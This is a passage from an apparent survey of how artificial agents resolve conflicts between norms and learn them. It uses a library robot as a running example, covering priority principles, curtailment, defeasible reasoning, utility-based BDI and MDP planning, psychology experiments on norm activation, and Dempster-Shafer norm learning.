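Designers can look for conflicts before the system starts. One program for electronic contracts builds an automaton that accepts every sequence of actions satisfying the contract, which exposes states where the only option is a violation. But Gaertner and colleagues, whose marketplace appeared in the previous section, proved that guaranteeing a conflict-free set of norms at design time is computationally intractable in their model. In an open system, new norms may also arrive after the system starts. Checking while the system runs often takes less computation, because the program only has to compare each new norm with those already in force.

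### Ranking the norms

Most of the surveyed methods resolve a conflict by giving one norm priority. They take three principles from law:

- *Lex superior* prefers the norm from the higher authority. The director outranks the front desk, so the robot does not deliver the book.
- *Lex posterior* prefers the more recent norm. The delivery rule is newer, so the robot delivers the book.
- *Lex specialis* prefers the more specific norm. Neither range of rooms contains the other, so this principle gives no answer. If the delivery rule covered only rooms 5 to 8, it would win.

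The principles therefore need a ranking of their own. García-Camino and colleagues require the designer to put them all in order. Şensoy and colleagues restrict when each principle applies, so that recency counts only between norms from the same authority. That seems right for the library, where the front desk should not be able to overrule the director just by issuing a later norm.

Other methods are designed to keep as many norms as possible. Oren and colleagues draw a graph in which each norm is a node and each conflict is a line between two nodes. One of their heuristics keeps the largest set of norms with no lines between them. This works well when one norm conflicts with many others, but when there are only two norms, as in the library example, the choice between them is arbitrary.

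### Curtailing a norm

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman narrow one of the norms until the two no longer overlap. If the director's authority takes priority, the delivery rule is narrowed to rooms 11 to 20. If deliveries take priority, the quiet rule is narrowed to rooms 1 to 4. The method still needs a policy for choosing which norm to narrow.

Curtailing the quiet rule permanently would allow deliveries to rooms 5 to 10 even when nobody there had asked for anything. The system can be more precise by working with norm instances. When the request arrives, it adds the obligation deliver(7) and removes only room 7 from the ban. Once the robot has delivered the book, the system drops the obligation and puts room 7 back under the ban.

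The algorithms that add and remove norms in this way take exponential time in the worst case. Gaertner and colleagues instead attach a list of excluded values to each norm, and report that their method takes linear time.

People can also resolve a conflict by changing the norms. In work by Kollingbaum and colleagues, the parties to a contract renegotiate it when an agent reports a conflict. They may relax an obligation, narrow a prohibition or add a temporary permission. Li's method deals with conflicts between two institutions that govern the same agents. A learning program finds all the revisions of the less important institution's rules that would remove the conflict, and picks the one that changes the rules least.

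Sometimes the agent can change the situation instead of the norms. Şensoy and colleagues use a planner to find actions that would make one of the conflicting norms expire. The person whose phone rang in the library did this by walking outside, and the robot could ask the reader to move to room 12. The planning problem is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are likely to take too long to solve.

### Letting later statements make exceptions

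People often state a general rule and add exceptions later. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives the example of a sister who said weeks ago, "Do not help me cook", and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables". The calculus separates normative testimony (what the speaker has said) from the norms a listener may infer from it. These inferences are defeasible, meaning later information can cancel them.

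How far an inference reaches depends on the kind of norm. If you must wear a helmet on a bike, you must wear head protection on a bike at night. An obligation thus extends to more general actions and more specific contexts. A prohibition extends to more specific actions, so a ban on helping to cook also covers helping to cook vegetables. In outline, the rule for prohibitions is:

If a is forbidden in context C, we can infer that b is forbidden in context D, provided that b is a way of doing a, D is a case of C, and no later statement has made an exception.

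The exception must concern an action at least as specific as the one the speaker banned, in a context that includes D. Similar rules cover obligations and optional actions.

In the library example, one can treat the director and the front desk as a single speaker. Their norms concern the same action in overlapping contexts, which Olson and colleagues call a direct conflict. They prove that the later statement completely defeats the earlier one where the contexts overlap. The robot therefore delivers the book to room 7 without anyone having to rewrite the quiet rule, which still holds for room 3, and for room 7 when nobody there has requested anything.

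They also argue that some of the conflicts that specificity is said to resolve do not exist. Suppose somebody says that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook in the morning is optional. You can satisfy the duty to cook in many ways, so it never required you to help in the morning. The two norms therefore don't conflict, although the usual account is that the more specific one wins.

A drawback of relying on the order of statements is that a later general rule can cancel an earlier exception. In Horty's example about table manners, if a host first says that guests should eat asparagus with their fingers and later says that they should not eat with their fingers, then under the calculus the ban cancels the earlier instruction. The calculus also models only one speaker or institution at a time, so if the robot treats the director and the front desk as separate speakers, it can work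 out what each wants but not which to obey.

### Choosing a plan by its violations

An agent can also keep both norms in force and ask which violation would do less harm. Shams and colleagues, for example, give each violation a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 3 for breaking the quiet rule and 1 for failing to deliver the book, the robot should leave the book where it is unless delivering it achieves another goal worth more than 2.

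Belief-desire-intention agents can make the same comparison among their ready-made plans. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, describe an architecture called ν-BDI ("nu-BDI") that adds norms to the usual reasoning cycle:

1. The agent perceives events and updates its beliefs.
2. It activates any norms whose conditions now hold and drops those that have expired.
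3. It finds the plans that suit the latest event, together with every way of filling in their variables.
4. It simulates each option and counts the norms that the option would fulfil or violate.
5. It adopts the option with the highest utility and carries out one step of an adopted plan.

The utility of an option p is:

utility(p) = base(p) + f × w_f − v × w_v

Here base(p) is the value of the goals that plan p achieves, f and v are the numbers of norms it fulfils and violates, and w_f and w_v are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation.

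In their example, area 1 is flooding. The plan is to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates a ban on evacuating people there. Another norm requires the services to come from area 2, 3 or 4. The agent has six options, and with a base value of 0 and weights of 1 they compare as follows:

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on evacuating to area 2 | Duty to send services from nearby | Utility |
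|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends the services from area 4. An agent that looked only for a plan suited to a flood might have chosen any of the six.

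The norms here conflict only if the good option is missing. If area 4 had no services to send, three options would tie at 0, including one that moves people into an unsafe area. The formula cannot break the tie because it gives every violation the same weight. The library robot has the same problem, since delivering the book and not delivering it each fulfil one norm and violate one. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that many variations on the formula are possible, and an obvious one would be to give each norm its own weight.

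*Nu-BDI*, an earlier version by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, marks each step of each plan with the limits that the active norms impose on it. The number of checks is at most the number of plans times the number of steps in the longest plan times the number of active norms. With 20 plans of up to 5 steps and 10 active norms, that is at most 1,000 checks. Both versions then rank plans by utility. Rejecting every plan that breaks a norm would be simpler, but the agent could then do nothing when a task is impossible without a violation.

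BOID, an older architecture, ranks an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Obligations override desires in a "social" agent, and the reverse holds in a "selfish" one. This ranking resolves conflicts between obligations and desires, but it is little help when two obligations conflict. Meneguzzi and colleagues add that BOID has seen little practical use, partly because designers find it hard to understand how large sets of rules will interact.

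### When actions have uncertain results

ν-BDI assumes that every action succeeds, but a real robot may drop the book or get stuck. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, allow for this by using a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. They write the norms in linear temporal logic and give each a weight for its importance. A conflict, in their sense, is a situation in which the probability of obeying all the norms is zero.

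Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, explains how they measure violations. Take a history of states and actions, and find the smallest set of time steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the norm. The size of that set is the violation cost, with later steps usually counting for less. The agent looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that minimises the expected value of:

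w₁ × Viol₁ + w₂ × Viol₂ + … + wₙ × Violₙ

For a request from room 7, the library's norms become:

- G(quiet → ¬deliver), with weight 3: during quiet hours, the robot is never delivering.
- G(request → deliver), with weight 1: whenever a request is open, the robot is delivering.

Suppose that each time step lasts ten minutes and that later steps count as much as earlier ones. A delivery takes one step with probability 3/4, but with probability 1/4 the robot gets stuck among the chairs and takes three. The expected length is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 steps. The robot can go at once or wait until quiet hours end at 5 p.m.:

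| Time of request | Expected cost of going at once | Cost of waiting until 5 p.m. | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 6 × 1 = 6 | Go at once |
| 4.30 p.m. | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Wait |

Setting out partway through the wait brings a higher penalty than the better choice in both cases. A fixed penalty for each violation would not distinguish the two requests, because it ignores how long a violation lasts. The choice also depends on the probabilities. A robot that expected every delivery to take one step would calculate a penalty of 3 for going at 4.30 and would have no reason to prefer waiting.

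In the general case, the program finds the best policy by first turning each norm into an automaton that tracks whether the history so far satisfies it. It then combines these automata with the original model and solves the result by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves its estimate of each state's value. The combined model can become very large, since ten norms can multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 even if each automaton has only two states.

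Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task, and Kasenberg reports that in each setting the agent's behaviour matched their intuitions about what was right. This is encouraging, but intuition is a weak test when the same people choose the weights. Linear temporal logic also has no deontic operators, so the agent can minimise violations but cannot reason in complex ways about its duties.

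### Who sets the priorities?

Norms rarely come with rankings or weights. Each remedy needs information that somebody has to supply:

| Remedy | Information it needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by authority | Who issued each norm, and which issuers outrank others | The system can record the issuer, but the organisation has to rank them |
| Ranking by recency | When each norm was issued | The system's records |
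| Ranking by specificity | Which actions, roles and places include which others | The designer |
| Curtailment | The exact range of each norm, and a policy for which one to narrow | The designer or the issuers |
| Defeasible calculus | The order of the statements, and which actions and contexts include which others | The speakers and the designer |
| ν-BDI | The effects of every action, the value of each goal, and weights for fulfilment and violation | The designer |
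| Markov decision process | The probabilities of each action's results, and a weight for each norm | The designer, or estimates from observed behaviour |

Recency is the easiest criterion to apply because a computer can record dates automatically, which may explain some of its appeal. But a norm's date is poor evidence of its importance. Weights can express importance directly, though few librarians could say whether a minute of noise is three or four times as bad as a minute of waiting. Kasenberg describes an algorithm that infers the weights from behaviour. It searches for the weights whose best policy most closely matches what people did.

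Even a well-chosen ranking can fail when priorities depend on the context. If the director always outranks the front desk, the robot stays out of room 7 whether the reader wants a novel or a first-aid kit. Rankings of whole roles are especially crude. Cholvy and Cuppens consider a Christian soldier who has orders to kill an enemy, and resolve the conflict by ranking the role of soldier above that of Christian. Every norm for soldiers then takes precedence over every norm for Christians, even on matters far less serious than killing. They accept, however, that the ranking may vary between individuals, particularly in moral dilemmas.

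One option is to make the ranking conditional. Giannikis and Daskalopulu write priorities as default rules, so the library could give the quiet rule priority in general and the delivery rule priority in a medical emergency. This handles the first-aid kit case, but the priority rules can themselves conflict, and someone has to anticipate the emergencies.

Designers can also write the priorities into the norms. Boella and colleagues did this in 2012 with norms from input/output logic. To give the quiet rule priority, they would change the pair (request, deliver) to (request ∧ not quiet, deliver), where "not quiet" means that the system has no information that quiet hours are in force. An exception for first aid would be added to the conditions in the same way. The norms then no longer conflict, but each exception makes their conditions longer.

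Weighted violations offer a partial answer, since with the same weights the robot entered room 7 at 4 p.m. and stayed out at 4.30. The weights can reflect how long a violation lasts and how likely it is, but not that the same delay is far worse for someone who is bleeding. That requires a separate norm for first aid, or weights that depend on the context. Criado and colleagues' architecture MaNEA lets the importance of a norm vary with the context. Meneguzzi and colleagues object that designers would struggle to choose all the numbers it needs, because the numbers' combined effect may be unpredictable.

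Conditional priorities and context-dependent weights also work only if the robot can identify its context. A rule that puts emergencies first does not help the reader in room 7 if the robot classifies the request for a first-aid kit as an ordinary delivery.

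## How people and robots recognise which norms a situation activates

People usually know how to behave when they walk into a library or a restaurant without being told which norms apply. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues study how people do this and what a robot would need to do the same. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that people learn norms flexibly, store them in a structured way, activate them according to context and keep updating them.

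Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm more narrowly than most researchers on multi-agent systems do. They describe it as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it. The share who follow it is the norm's prevalence, and the strength of the demand is its normative demand. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of one another, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a common preference. By this definition, a new library rule becomes a norm only once readers obey it and hold others to it, even though a monitor could enforce it as soon as the director issued it.

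### Listing the norms of a scene

In their first task, Sarathy and colleagues measured which norms come to mind. They hired 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, and showed each of them four pictures of everyday scenes. For each picture, they had 60 seconds to type as many actions as they could that one is allowed, not allowed, or supposed to do there. Each person answered only one of these three questions.

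When asked what is permitted in a library, 84% of people wrote that one may read, and 68% that one may study. The lists for different scenes hardly overlapped. Of the 56 actions in the eight scenes' top-seven lists, only five appeared for more than one scene.

In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) used the same task to compare permissions, prohibitions and prescriptions (the psychologists' word for norms that require an action). They analysed the answers of 119 people. The scenes were a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. Participants read a sentence before each picture that gave the role they should imagine, because a waiter and a customer have different duties. Two coders grouped answers that meant the same thing, and the researchers then selected the ten most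 common norms of each type for each scene.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Average share of people who named each top-ten norm | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |

People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less, and often gave the same ones for different scenes. The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain these differences. "Not allowed" contains a negation, which may take longer to process, so the researchers asked what was "forbidden" in a replication with 120 people per norm type, and found the same differences. They also asked some people what each scene brought to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations, so the task seems to bring out norms and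 not just words people connect with restaurants.

### Recognising a norm

People may accept a norm that they didn't think to list. In a second experiment, Sarathy and colleagues showed 360 people the same pictures, each with 14 actions that appeared one at a time. Seven were actions that people had often listed for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. For permissions, participants accepted 97.2% of the actions listed for the scene and 66.1% of those from other scenes. For the library, they accepted 99% of the listed actions but only 43% of those from other scenes, which included eating and running.

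Malle and colleagues reported results for all three types of norm in 2021, along with the time people took to answer "yes":

| | Own norms accepted | Imported norms accepted | Time to accept own | Time to accept imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

This study also recruited 360 people and used the same design and questions as the 2017 study. The two papers are probably based on the same data, so their agreement does not count as independent confirmation.

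When choosing which norms to import from other scenes, the researchers left out some that would make no sense, such as checking out books in a public restroom. This probably raised the acceptance rates. Participants still accepted about half of the imported prescriptions, although very few prescriptions had appeared on more than one scene's list. The norms that come to mind in a scene are therefore much more specific to it than the norms that apply there. A designer who stored only the norms people listed for a library would miss many that they would have recognised.

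### Why prohibitions may work differently

Malle and colleagues suggest that a scene brings its prescriptions to mind directly, while people retrieve many prohibitions only when they consider a particular action. This would be efficient because a few prescriptions are enough to guide someone's behaviour, whereas every scene has an enormous number of prohibited actions, most of which nobody there would consider. For example, nudity needs an explicit ban on beaches where it is prohibited, because some beaches permit it, but murder does not need an explicit ban on any beach.

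The reaction times fit this account. People accepted a scene's own prescriptions 243 ms faster than imported ones, as expected if the picture had already activated them. Prohibitions showed no such advantage. People were also slow to reject permissions, at 1,715 ms, compared with 1,443 ms for prescriptions and 1,779 ms for prohibitions. Denying that an action is permitted amounts to judging it forbidden, so whatever slows responses to prohibitions may also slow these rejections.

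Another possible explanation is that many prohibitions really do apply in several scenes. If fighting is forbidden in the library as well as on the beach, people are right to accept the ban in both places and have no reason to be faster in one than in the other. Malle and colleagues respond with d′, a measure of how well people distinguish a scene's own norms from imported ones, which was 1.44 for prescriptions and only 0.50 for prohibitions. But d′ is calculated from the same kind of acceptance rates as in the table, so it cannot show why people accepted the imported prohibitions.

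People's overall slowness to accept prohibitions is better evidence for their account, since even a scene's own prohibitions took longer to accept than imported prescriptions. Malle and colleagues cannot readily explain why a scene's own prohibitions also took longer to accept than imported ones. In an unfinished replication with new scenes, people took equally long to accept both kinds of prohibition.

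All these results come from online participants and eight quite distinct public scenes. The researchers chose public places because people are most likely to share norms for them, so the findings may not extend to private homes. Dangerous places might bring more prohibitions to mind. The pictures were also still, although what people are doing is often a good clue to what is appropriate. *Can the Identity of a Behavior Setting Be Perceived Through Patterns* instead used animations of settings and had people rate how appropriate various activities would be. Its discussion stresses that most settings leave people considerable freedom.

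### Planning with prescriptions first

Most of the software for normative systems activates prescriptions and prohibitions in the same way. A ν-BDI agent, for example, activates every norm whose conditions hold and then checks its options against all of them. In 2019, Malle and colleagues proposed giving each type its own role in planning:

- Prescriptions generate goals, and a stronger normative demand gives a goal higher priority.
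- Permissions confirm goals that the robot already has.
- Prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal when an action or outcome along the way is forbidden.

A robot could need far too much computation to compare every possible plan with every norm, so one proposal is to start from the prescriptions for the current context. If a goal is not among those prescriptions, the robot can ask whether to pursue it.

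A designer could apply the same idea by storing prohibitions under the actions they forbid. Suppose an agent has 20 plans of five steps each, and eight prohibitions are active. Checking every step against every prohibition takes 20 × 5 × 8 = 800 comparisons. If looking up an action returns one prohibition on average, the agent needs about 100.

Like conflict detection, the lookup works only if somebody has told the robot how actions are related, for example that opening a squeaky door makes noise. The division between the types also depends on wording, since a duty to be quiet and a ban on making noise are logically equivalent. A robot would load the first on entering the library, but retrieve the second only when it considered a noisy action. A robot need not copy people's slowness with prohibitions, and in an operating theatre it would be safer to load the most important ones at the door.

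Prohibitions also affect how an agent should score its plans. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) argue in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that a robot should lose points for violating norms but gain none for complying, because otherwise it would collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it was not breaking. The ν-BDI formula does reward compliance, so one option can outscore another just because more prohibitions apply to it.

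### Whole contexts or single features

Before it can plan, the robot has to work out from what it perceives which norms apply. The 2019 paper describes two ways of doing this. In the first, the robot classifies the whole context and then loads that context's norms. It classifies the context using features such as the place, the time of day, the type of event, who is present in what role, and its own role. Malle and colleagues find it more plausible that the agent estimates the most likely context from the features it has observed than that it checks a long list of conditions that must all be met.

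Suppose that a library holds a sale of old books in its reading room. The robot sees people working at desks, and it also sees price tags. With some invented figures, one can calculate what it should conclude:

| | Library | Bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing people at desks | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of seeing price tags | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Chance of seeing both | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

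If the robot considered the two places equally likely beforehand and treats the features as independent, the probability that it is in a bookshop is 0.09 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 69%. It therefore loads the norms for a bookshop, where people must pay for books but may talk. These norms don't include a duty to be quiet, although people are working a few metres away.

In the second model, single features activate single norms, and the robot does not need to work out where it is. The people at desks activate the norm of being quiet, and the price tags activate the norm of paying, so the robot gets both right. This model depends on features occurring together in combinations that activate the right norms for the context. It would do worse in a furniture showroom, where desks and bookshelves might activate the duty to be quiet even though nobody is reading. A robot that classified the whole context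 would probably recognise a shop from the sofas and tills.

Nobody knows which model describes people. The picture experiments cannot settle the question because each picture shows a whole scene and its features together. Scenes with mixed features, like the book sale, would make a better test. Perhaps neither model covers all norms. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* argues that norms probably depend on various mechanisms, which differ between norms and between individuals.

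A robot could combine the two models. Malle and colleagues suggest that a few conspicuous objects or people could activate some norms, which would narrow down the possible contexts, since most norms are specific to a few contexts. The robot would then look for further features to confirm its guess. At the book sale, the norms of being quiet and of paying would point to different contexts, so the robot would have reason to look more closely before dropping either norm.

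Designers can make recognition easier by limiting the robot to one domain, such as a nursing home, and giving it a list of reliable signs for each context there. In 2019, Malle and colleagues judged that artificial agents could not yet recognise the relations that define many contexts, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain place. Models that read images have made that judgement out of date, and newer benchmarks test whether agents act on the norms of a scene. *NormAct* (2026) tests agents with no hint, with the general category of a norm, or with the specific rule, to distinguish agents that cannot follow a norm from those that fail to think of it. *LUDIUS* (2026) reverses some household rules to check whether a robot follows the rules of the house or the usual custom.

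### How strong a norm is and how many people follow it

Once a norm is active, the robot needs to know how much it matters. Ordinary deontic operators do not express this, but everyday language does. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, tested whether people agree on the order of words such as "suggested" and "required". In the last of four studies, 190 people ranked eight terms for either prescriptions or prohibitions. They then imagined learning the norms of a new community, and rated from 1 to 11 how strongly each term meant that the community wanted or opposed an action. Malle selected five clearly separate levels for each type, shown here with their average ratings:

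| Level | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Required (10.30) | Forbidden (10.58) |
| Strong | Expected (8.87) | Barred (9.47) |
| Medium | Called for (7.31) | Unacceptable (7.31) |
| Weak | Encouraged (6.31) | Objectionable (5.89) |
| Weakest | Suggested (5.36) | Frowned upon (4.25) |

This vocabulary would help a librarian tell a robot which norms matter most, because choosing between "frowned upon" and "forbidden" is easier than choosing a numerical weight. But the words may only rank norms. Malle leaves open whether the steps between the words are equal, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights have to express how many times worse one violation is than another. Different people rated the two columns, so the matching scores for "called for" and "unacceptable" don't show that the two are equally strong. Malle also doesn't know whether the words keep their strength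 when they describe particular actions.

Normative demand and prevalence usually rise together, but not always. When norms are changing, people may still demand something that fewer and fewer of them do. Most people may also follow a weak norm because it benefits them.

Measuring a norm's prevalence is harder than it looks from the experiments. Malle and colleagues reported in 2019 that the eight most common norms for a scene had prevalence rates from 94% to 21%. These figures are the share of participants who mentioned a norm, not the share of people who obey it. Almost everybody wears clothes in a library, but few would list that as a norm. People can also misjudge what others do and expect. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* allows for "illusory" norms, which somebody endorses although the rest of the community doesn't follow them or expect others to.

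Malle and colleagues propose that people store the norms for a context as a network. Each node is an instruction with its own normative demand, and the links represent how likely two norms are to be active together. Strong or widely shared norms form the core, and weaker ones form the periphery. In a library, for example, being quiet would probably be closer to the core than pushing in one's chair.

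The evidence for such networks is still limited. In the 2021 study, people tended to list the most widely shared norms first, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.26). A network of norms would also have to differ from a network of word meanings, since "table" and "chair" are closely associated words but people should eat at a table and sit on a chair.

### Writing context into the operator

Sarathy and colleagues wrote norms as conditionals, with an arrow from the context to the deontic operator. By 2019, Malle and colleagues preferred a two-place operator, D(action, context), partly because of the problems that Chisholm's example raises for the material conditional. This operator relates an action, such as shouting, directly to a context, such as a library, regardless of where the person is.

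The operator can also take a value between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for an optional action. Talking might have a value of 0.1 in a library and 0.5 in a restaurant. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to add prevalence as a confidence interval around the value.

D(action, context) resembles the dyadic operator O(q | p), but Malle and colleagues give no truth conditions or detachment rules for it. A robot can look up the values for its current context if it is in only one. If a reader collapses in the library, the robot is in both a library and an emergency, and shouting for help may have different values in the two contexts.

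In 2020, Malle and colleagues dealt with such cases by dividing contexts into variants. In their example, a robot that assists nurses should be quiet in a patient's room, but should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself when it delivers medication. Each of these situations is a separate variant with its own norms. Contexts, actions and levels of demand form a three-dimensional grid, which they call a norm cube. Most actions have no value in most contexts, so the robot treats them as irrelevant there.

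The number of variants can still grow quickly. If six yes-or-no features affect what the robot should do in a patient's room, the room has 2⁶ = 64 variants. Designers can define some of them in advance, but the robot will have to learn others as it works, and it will also need to improve its estimates of prevalence. Watching people is usually not enough to estimate prevalence, so Malle and colleagues propose that the designer supply a starting value, which the robot updates by observing community members and asking them what they do.

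## Learning norms from behaviour and from what people say

A norm cube for a hospital robot can become too large to fill in by hand. If the robot works in 12 broad contexts with 64 variants each and can perform 50 actions, the cube has 12 × 64 × 50 = 38,400 cells. Most will stay empty, but somebody has to decide which ones. Norms also differ between communities and change over time, and people rarely write them down. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, add that many norms, such as dress codes, are arbitrary, so nobody could work them out from general principles.

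Some norms also depend on events that a designer cannot foresee. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2021) give the example of an elder-care system that should not ask a woman about her husband if he has just died. An agent that works among people therefore has to learn many of its norms from them.

### Belief and plausibility

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, describe somebody's first visit to a library. Some people are reading, others are talking loudly despite a sign that bans talking, and a child runs along the shelves before sitting down next to an adult. A single probability cannot express both which way such evidence points and how much of it there is, so they give each norm an interval. They take the interval from Dempster-Shafer theory, which divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities:

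- The frame of discernment, Θ, is a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true.
- The mass function, m, gives each set of possibilities a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the empty set gets 0.
- The belief in a set A, written Bel(A), is the total weight of A and all its subsets.
- The plausibility of A, written Pl(A), is 1 − Bel(not A), which is all the weight that does not contradict A.

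Suppose some of the evidence on whether talking is permitted in the library is unclear. A weight of 0.5 supports "permitted", 0.2 supports "not permitted", and the unclear evidence leaves 0.3 on the set of both. The belief that talking is permitted is then 0.5 and its plausibility is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives the uncertainty interval [0.5, 0.8].

An agent that knows nothing has the interval [0, 1], while one with a lot of evidence, evenly divided, has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability of 0.5 would represent both. The theory also works without prior probabilities, which are hard to justify for the norms of an unfamiliar place.

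Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attach both the context C and the interval [α, β] to the deontic operator:

D_C^[α, β] A

Here α is the belief that the operator applies to action or state A in context C, and β is the plausibility. An interval of [1, 1] gives an ordinary deontic operator with no uncertainty. Their examples for a library include:

- O_library^[0.9, 1] quiet
- O_library^[0, 0.3] talking
- F_library^[0.3, 0.6] talking

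The agent is confident that it must be quiet and that it has no duty to talk, but is unsure whether talking is forbidden. Sarathy and colleagues describe the interval for the prohibition on talking as wider than the one for the duty to talk, but both are 0.3 wide. The difference is that the prohibition's interval is centred close to 0.5, so the evidence is divided.

### Updating a norm by hand

The algorithm learns a group of norms that share a context and an operator, such as everything that may be permitted in a library. Its evidence comes from sources, which can be people or signs. Each source endorses a norm (1), rejects it (0) or leaves it open, and the designer can give more weight to reliable sources. When a new piece of evidence d arrives, the algorithm updates each norm N as follows:

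new Bel(N) = p₁ × old Bel(N) + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

new Pl(N) = p₁ × old Pl(N) + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the past counts relative to the new evidence. Bel(N | d) and Pl(N | d) are the belief and plausibility of the norm given that evidence. Both are 1 after a clear "yes" and 0 after a clear "no".

Suppose an agent knows nothing about whether talking is permitted, and asks three people. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, the interval changes like this:

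| Answer | Belief | Plausibility | Width | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Yes | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| No | 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.288 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.544 |

Each answer, yes or no, multiplies the width by 0.8, so the width depends only on the number of answers and would be about 0.11 after ten. The centre depends on what people endorsed, rising with each "yes" and falling with the "no".

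The order of the answers also matters. If the "no" had come first, the final interval would have been [0.36, 0.872], centred at 0.616. Giving recent answers more influence helps when norms are changing, but in a stable community it only favours whoever the agent happened to ask last.

### From the library to the boardroom

In a first test, Sarathy and colleagues trained the algorithm on 30 people's judgements about a library and a jogging path. It learned that running is permitted on the path but not in the library. The later test made the context uncertain. Two simulated agents walked from a library into a boardroom, learning which actions were permitted in each. Their observations were people's answers in the picture survey. Agent 1's location was always certain, but Agent 2's was uncertain near the threshold, so Agent 2 counted its observations there as evidence about both places.

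| Permission | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

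Agent 1 distinguished between the two places, and its intervals stayed at [0, 1] where it had no data. However, the centres of its intervals were still too close to 0.5. For example, everybody accepted talking in the boardroom, but the centre of Agent 1's interval was only 0.81 because more than a third of the weight was still on its original ignorance.

Agent 2 was more confident than Agent 1 but less accurate. Its interval for talking in the library was much narrower, but the true figure of 42% lay outside it. The interval was narrower because Agent 2 had processed more answers, but some of them concerned the boardroom. It also came to believe that people may use computers in the boardroom, which nobody had told it. A narrow interval shows that an agent has a lot of evidence, but not that it has assigned the evidence to the right context.

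Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle suggest that agents could compare their intervals and count as agreeing if the intervals overlap or have similar centres. The overlap test would be too weak here, because the two intervals for talking in the library overlap between 0.57 and 0.64 even though Agent 1 leans towards a ban and Agent 2 towards a permission.

Survey answers are also much more informative than real observations. Each participant gave an opinion on every listed action, while watching someone read in a real library shows little more than that reading is acceptable. It doesn't show that using a computer is unacceptable, since the reader may not need one.

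### Learning from speech

Behaviour can also be misleading because people often do things they consider wrong. Cheating is common, as Olson and Forbus point out, but few people would call it permissible. They therefore store how common an action is separately from whether it is allowed. Their record of a norm, called a norm frame, has four slots:

- The context, such as a bus
- The behaviour, such as eating
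- The evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible
- The prevalence, which is continuously, often, sometimes, rarely or never

A frame needs a behaviour and at least one of two values, evaluation or prevalence, so an agent can start a frame from a single sentence and complete it later. "You should not eat on the bus" fills the evaluation slot, and "People rarely eat on the bus" fills the prevalence slot. Malle, Bello and Scheutz's definition of a norm, by contrast, requires both demand and prevalence.

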